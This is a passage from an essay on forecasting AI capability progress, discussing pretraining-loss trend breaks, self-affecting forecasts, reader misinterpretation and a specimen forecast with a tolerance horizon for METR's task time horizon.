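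OpenAI's data on pretraining show a sharper break. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

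gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI fixed a long-standing problem with scaling up pretraining, and that two years of ordinary research then paid off at once. This fits the timing. The size of the fall needs more explanation, because six months at the new rate equal about three and a half years at the old one. gw adds that OpenAI could also use computing power it had not yet exploited, which may fill the gap.

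The broader capability measures did not break at the same point. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long series of output words. If so, a model can get much better at predicting single words without improving as much on tasks that need long answers. Whatever the cause, a horizon calculated for one measure may not hold for another.

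A horizon cannot protect a forecast against a trend break. The forecaster can allow for breaks when setting the horizon and withdraw it when one appears, but it will still be least reliable when progress is changing fastest, which is when people most want it. This is the best argument against stating a horizon, although it is an even stronger argument against extrapolating without one.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

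A forecast of AI progress can lead people to slow that progress down or speed it up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each AI company set limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and discussed the drawbacks of such limits.

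If companies followed this plan, the loss would stop falling at the limit for a reason that does not appear in any hindcast. Other measures might keep rising because pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. A forecast of loss could then be wrong while a forecast of the task time horizon remained accurate.

An AI capability forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. In one AI Futures Project post, Lifland and colleagues forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and call for a pause or slowdown that would prevent this. If governments adopted one, the predicted date would be wrong, perhaps because the forecast had persuaded them to act.

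Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, much as climate scientists make their projections conditional on an emissions scenario. The forecaster should write the condition down in advance, because otherwise it would be too easy to blame a bad forecast on a change in policy. If the condition fails, the forecaster should leave the forecast out of the error record.

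The problem is smaller at short lead times. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a three-month forecast mostly concerns models already in training. A company or government can still delay their release.

### How readers might misread it

A forecast with a nine-month horizon can be accurate and still predict a dangerous capability next month, though a reader may take the horizon to mean that nothing dangerous can happen for nine months. The capability may already exist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

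A government that needs five years to build up an inspection agency has to plan beyond the forecast horizon, though some people may conclude that such planning is pointless. It cannot wait until five-year forecasts become accurate, so it has to choose a plan that would work under several scenarios.

People still misread the hurricane cone after years of seeing it, so these mistakes are likely. Robinson, in *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, reports that the Bank of England had a similar fear, that the public would take projections of its interest rate as promises. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, dismissed this and pointed to other central banks that publish such projections successfully. This is only partly reassuring, because a central bank sets its own interest rate and can explain why it departed from a projection, while AI forecasters don't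 control what they predict.

The risk that a stated horizon would confuse people is better judged against how they read AI forecasts now. Transformer describes posts that treat METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, which is far more than the chart measures. A horizon is unlikely to mislead people more than that. Publishers can reduce the risk by stating in the same sentence that the horizon is about accuracy and not safety, and by testing the wording on readers first.

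### Would a probability distribution be enough?

A forecaster who gives a full probability distribution for every future date doesn't need to state a horizon if the distribution is reliable. The range widens with lead time, and readers can find the point at which it becomes too wide for them. The tolerance horizon only summarises this information.

The distribution alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. The AI Futures Project's August forecast looked as complete before the November surprise as it did afterwards. A distribution over arrival dates is also hard to check because its main test comes only when the event happens, whereas a distribution over a measure's value on a fixed date can be checked once that date arrives.

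The Bank of England long used fan charts, which show a central forecast surrounded by bands of probability that widen into the future. In his review of the Bank's forecasting, Bernanke said the charts "should be eliminated" (quoted in City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform*). He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and told people little that the Bank could not say more directly. He preferred scenarios that show how policy would respond if the economy turned out differently. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

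This experience does not support using elaborate charts for AI forecasts. It is a weaker argument against stating a horizon, because one sentence about when errors are likely to exceed a factor of two directly states what a fan chart shows. Scenarios lack probabilities, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecaster was overconfident. AI forecasters could give probabilities up to the horizon and scenarios beyond it.

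### A specimen statement

This sample statement covers METR's task time horizon from 20 November 2026. METR did not issue it. The forecasts and ranges are illustrative, but they start from published measurements.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Longest 50 percent task time horizon that METR measures for any model public by the target date | METR's measure |
| Test set | METR's November 2026 tasks; if METR replaces them, the forecast counts only if it tests at least five older models on both sets | Illustrative |
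| Starting value | 27 hours | Published |
| Reference forecast | A doubling every seven months | Published |
| Tolerance | A typical error of a factor of two | Illustrative |
| Members | 12, from three starting values (19, 27 and 38 hours) and four doubling times (89 days, 3.6 months, 131 days and 196 days) | Doubling times published, starting values illustrative |
| Trend breaks | An even chance of one break within a year, which doubles or halves the growth rate | Illustrative |
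| Condition | No law or agreement that limits the training or release of models | Illustrative |
| Tolerance horizon | About nine months, to August 2027, but possibly as short as three | Calculated |
| Next revision | 20 February 2027, or sooner if a result falls outside the stated range | Illustrative |

The target includes the words "METR measures" because METR does not test every model. Its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a value. The page also records a March 2026 correction that affected earlier measurements, so a publisher would need to rescore old forecasts after any such correction.

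The numbers are as follows, with errors and spreads as factors either way:

| | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 45 hours | 76 hours | 216 hours |
| Reference forecast | 36 hours | 49 hours | 89 hours |
| Typical hindcast error | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Typical hindcast error of the reference | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Spread of the 12 members | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Spread with the allowance for trend breaks | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
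| Approximate 80% range | 30–68 hours | 42–138 hours | 67–700 hours |

The central forecast uses the members' average growth rate, a doubling every four months. The hindcasts apply that rate to METR's measurements from March, August and November 2025 and compare the results with later measurements. Each error in the table comes from only two forecasts. One of the six-month tests has a lead time of five months, and one of the 12-month tests has a lead time of 11 months. The last 12-month result also uses METR's new tasks.

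These hindcasts probably make the method look better than it is. A forecaster could have chosen a four-month doubling time in March 2025, but the one in the specimen was chosen with knowledge of what happened afterward.

The starting values differ by a factor of 1.4, roughly the uncertainty METR described for Claude Opus 4.5. The example omits ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a shared error in human task times, because the same error would affect both the starting value and the result. That error would matter if the example were a forecast of real work.

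With errors measured in doublings, the expected squared error after t months is

0.16 + 0.0046 · t² + 0.00054 · t³

The terms come from the starting value, the growth rate and the possible trend break. The horizon is the lead time at which their sum reaches one doubling, or a factor of two, which happens at a little over nine months. Without the allowance for a break, it would be 13.5 months. The shorter figure of three months comes from having only two tests. With so few, the true three-month error could be about three times the measured one, which would already be a factor of two.

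The allowance covers only moderate changes. If the growth rate doubled halfway through the year, the 12-month forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.8, but the result would still fall inside the range. If the growth rate doubled at the start of the year, the result would be about 1,700 hours, far above the range.

Most readers would need only a short version:

> The best public AI model that METR tests will probably have a task time horizon of 42 to 138 hours in May 2027. After about August 2027, the forecast is likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two. Only two past forecasts support each error estimate. The August date is a limit on the forecast's accuracy, and AI could become dangerous before then.

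Each revision would add to the record. If METR's best value in February 2027 were 60 hours, the three-month forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.3, and the publisher could average that error with the other two. If the value were 80 hours, it would fall outside the range, and the publisher would have to check whether the growth rate had changed before issuing another forecast.
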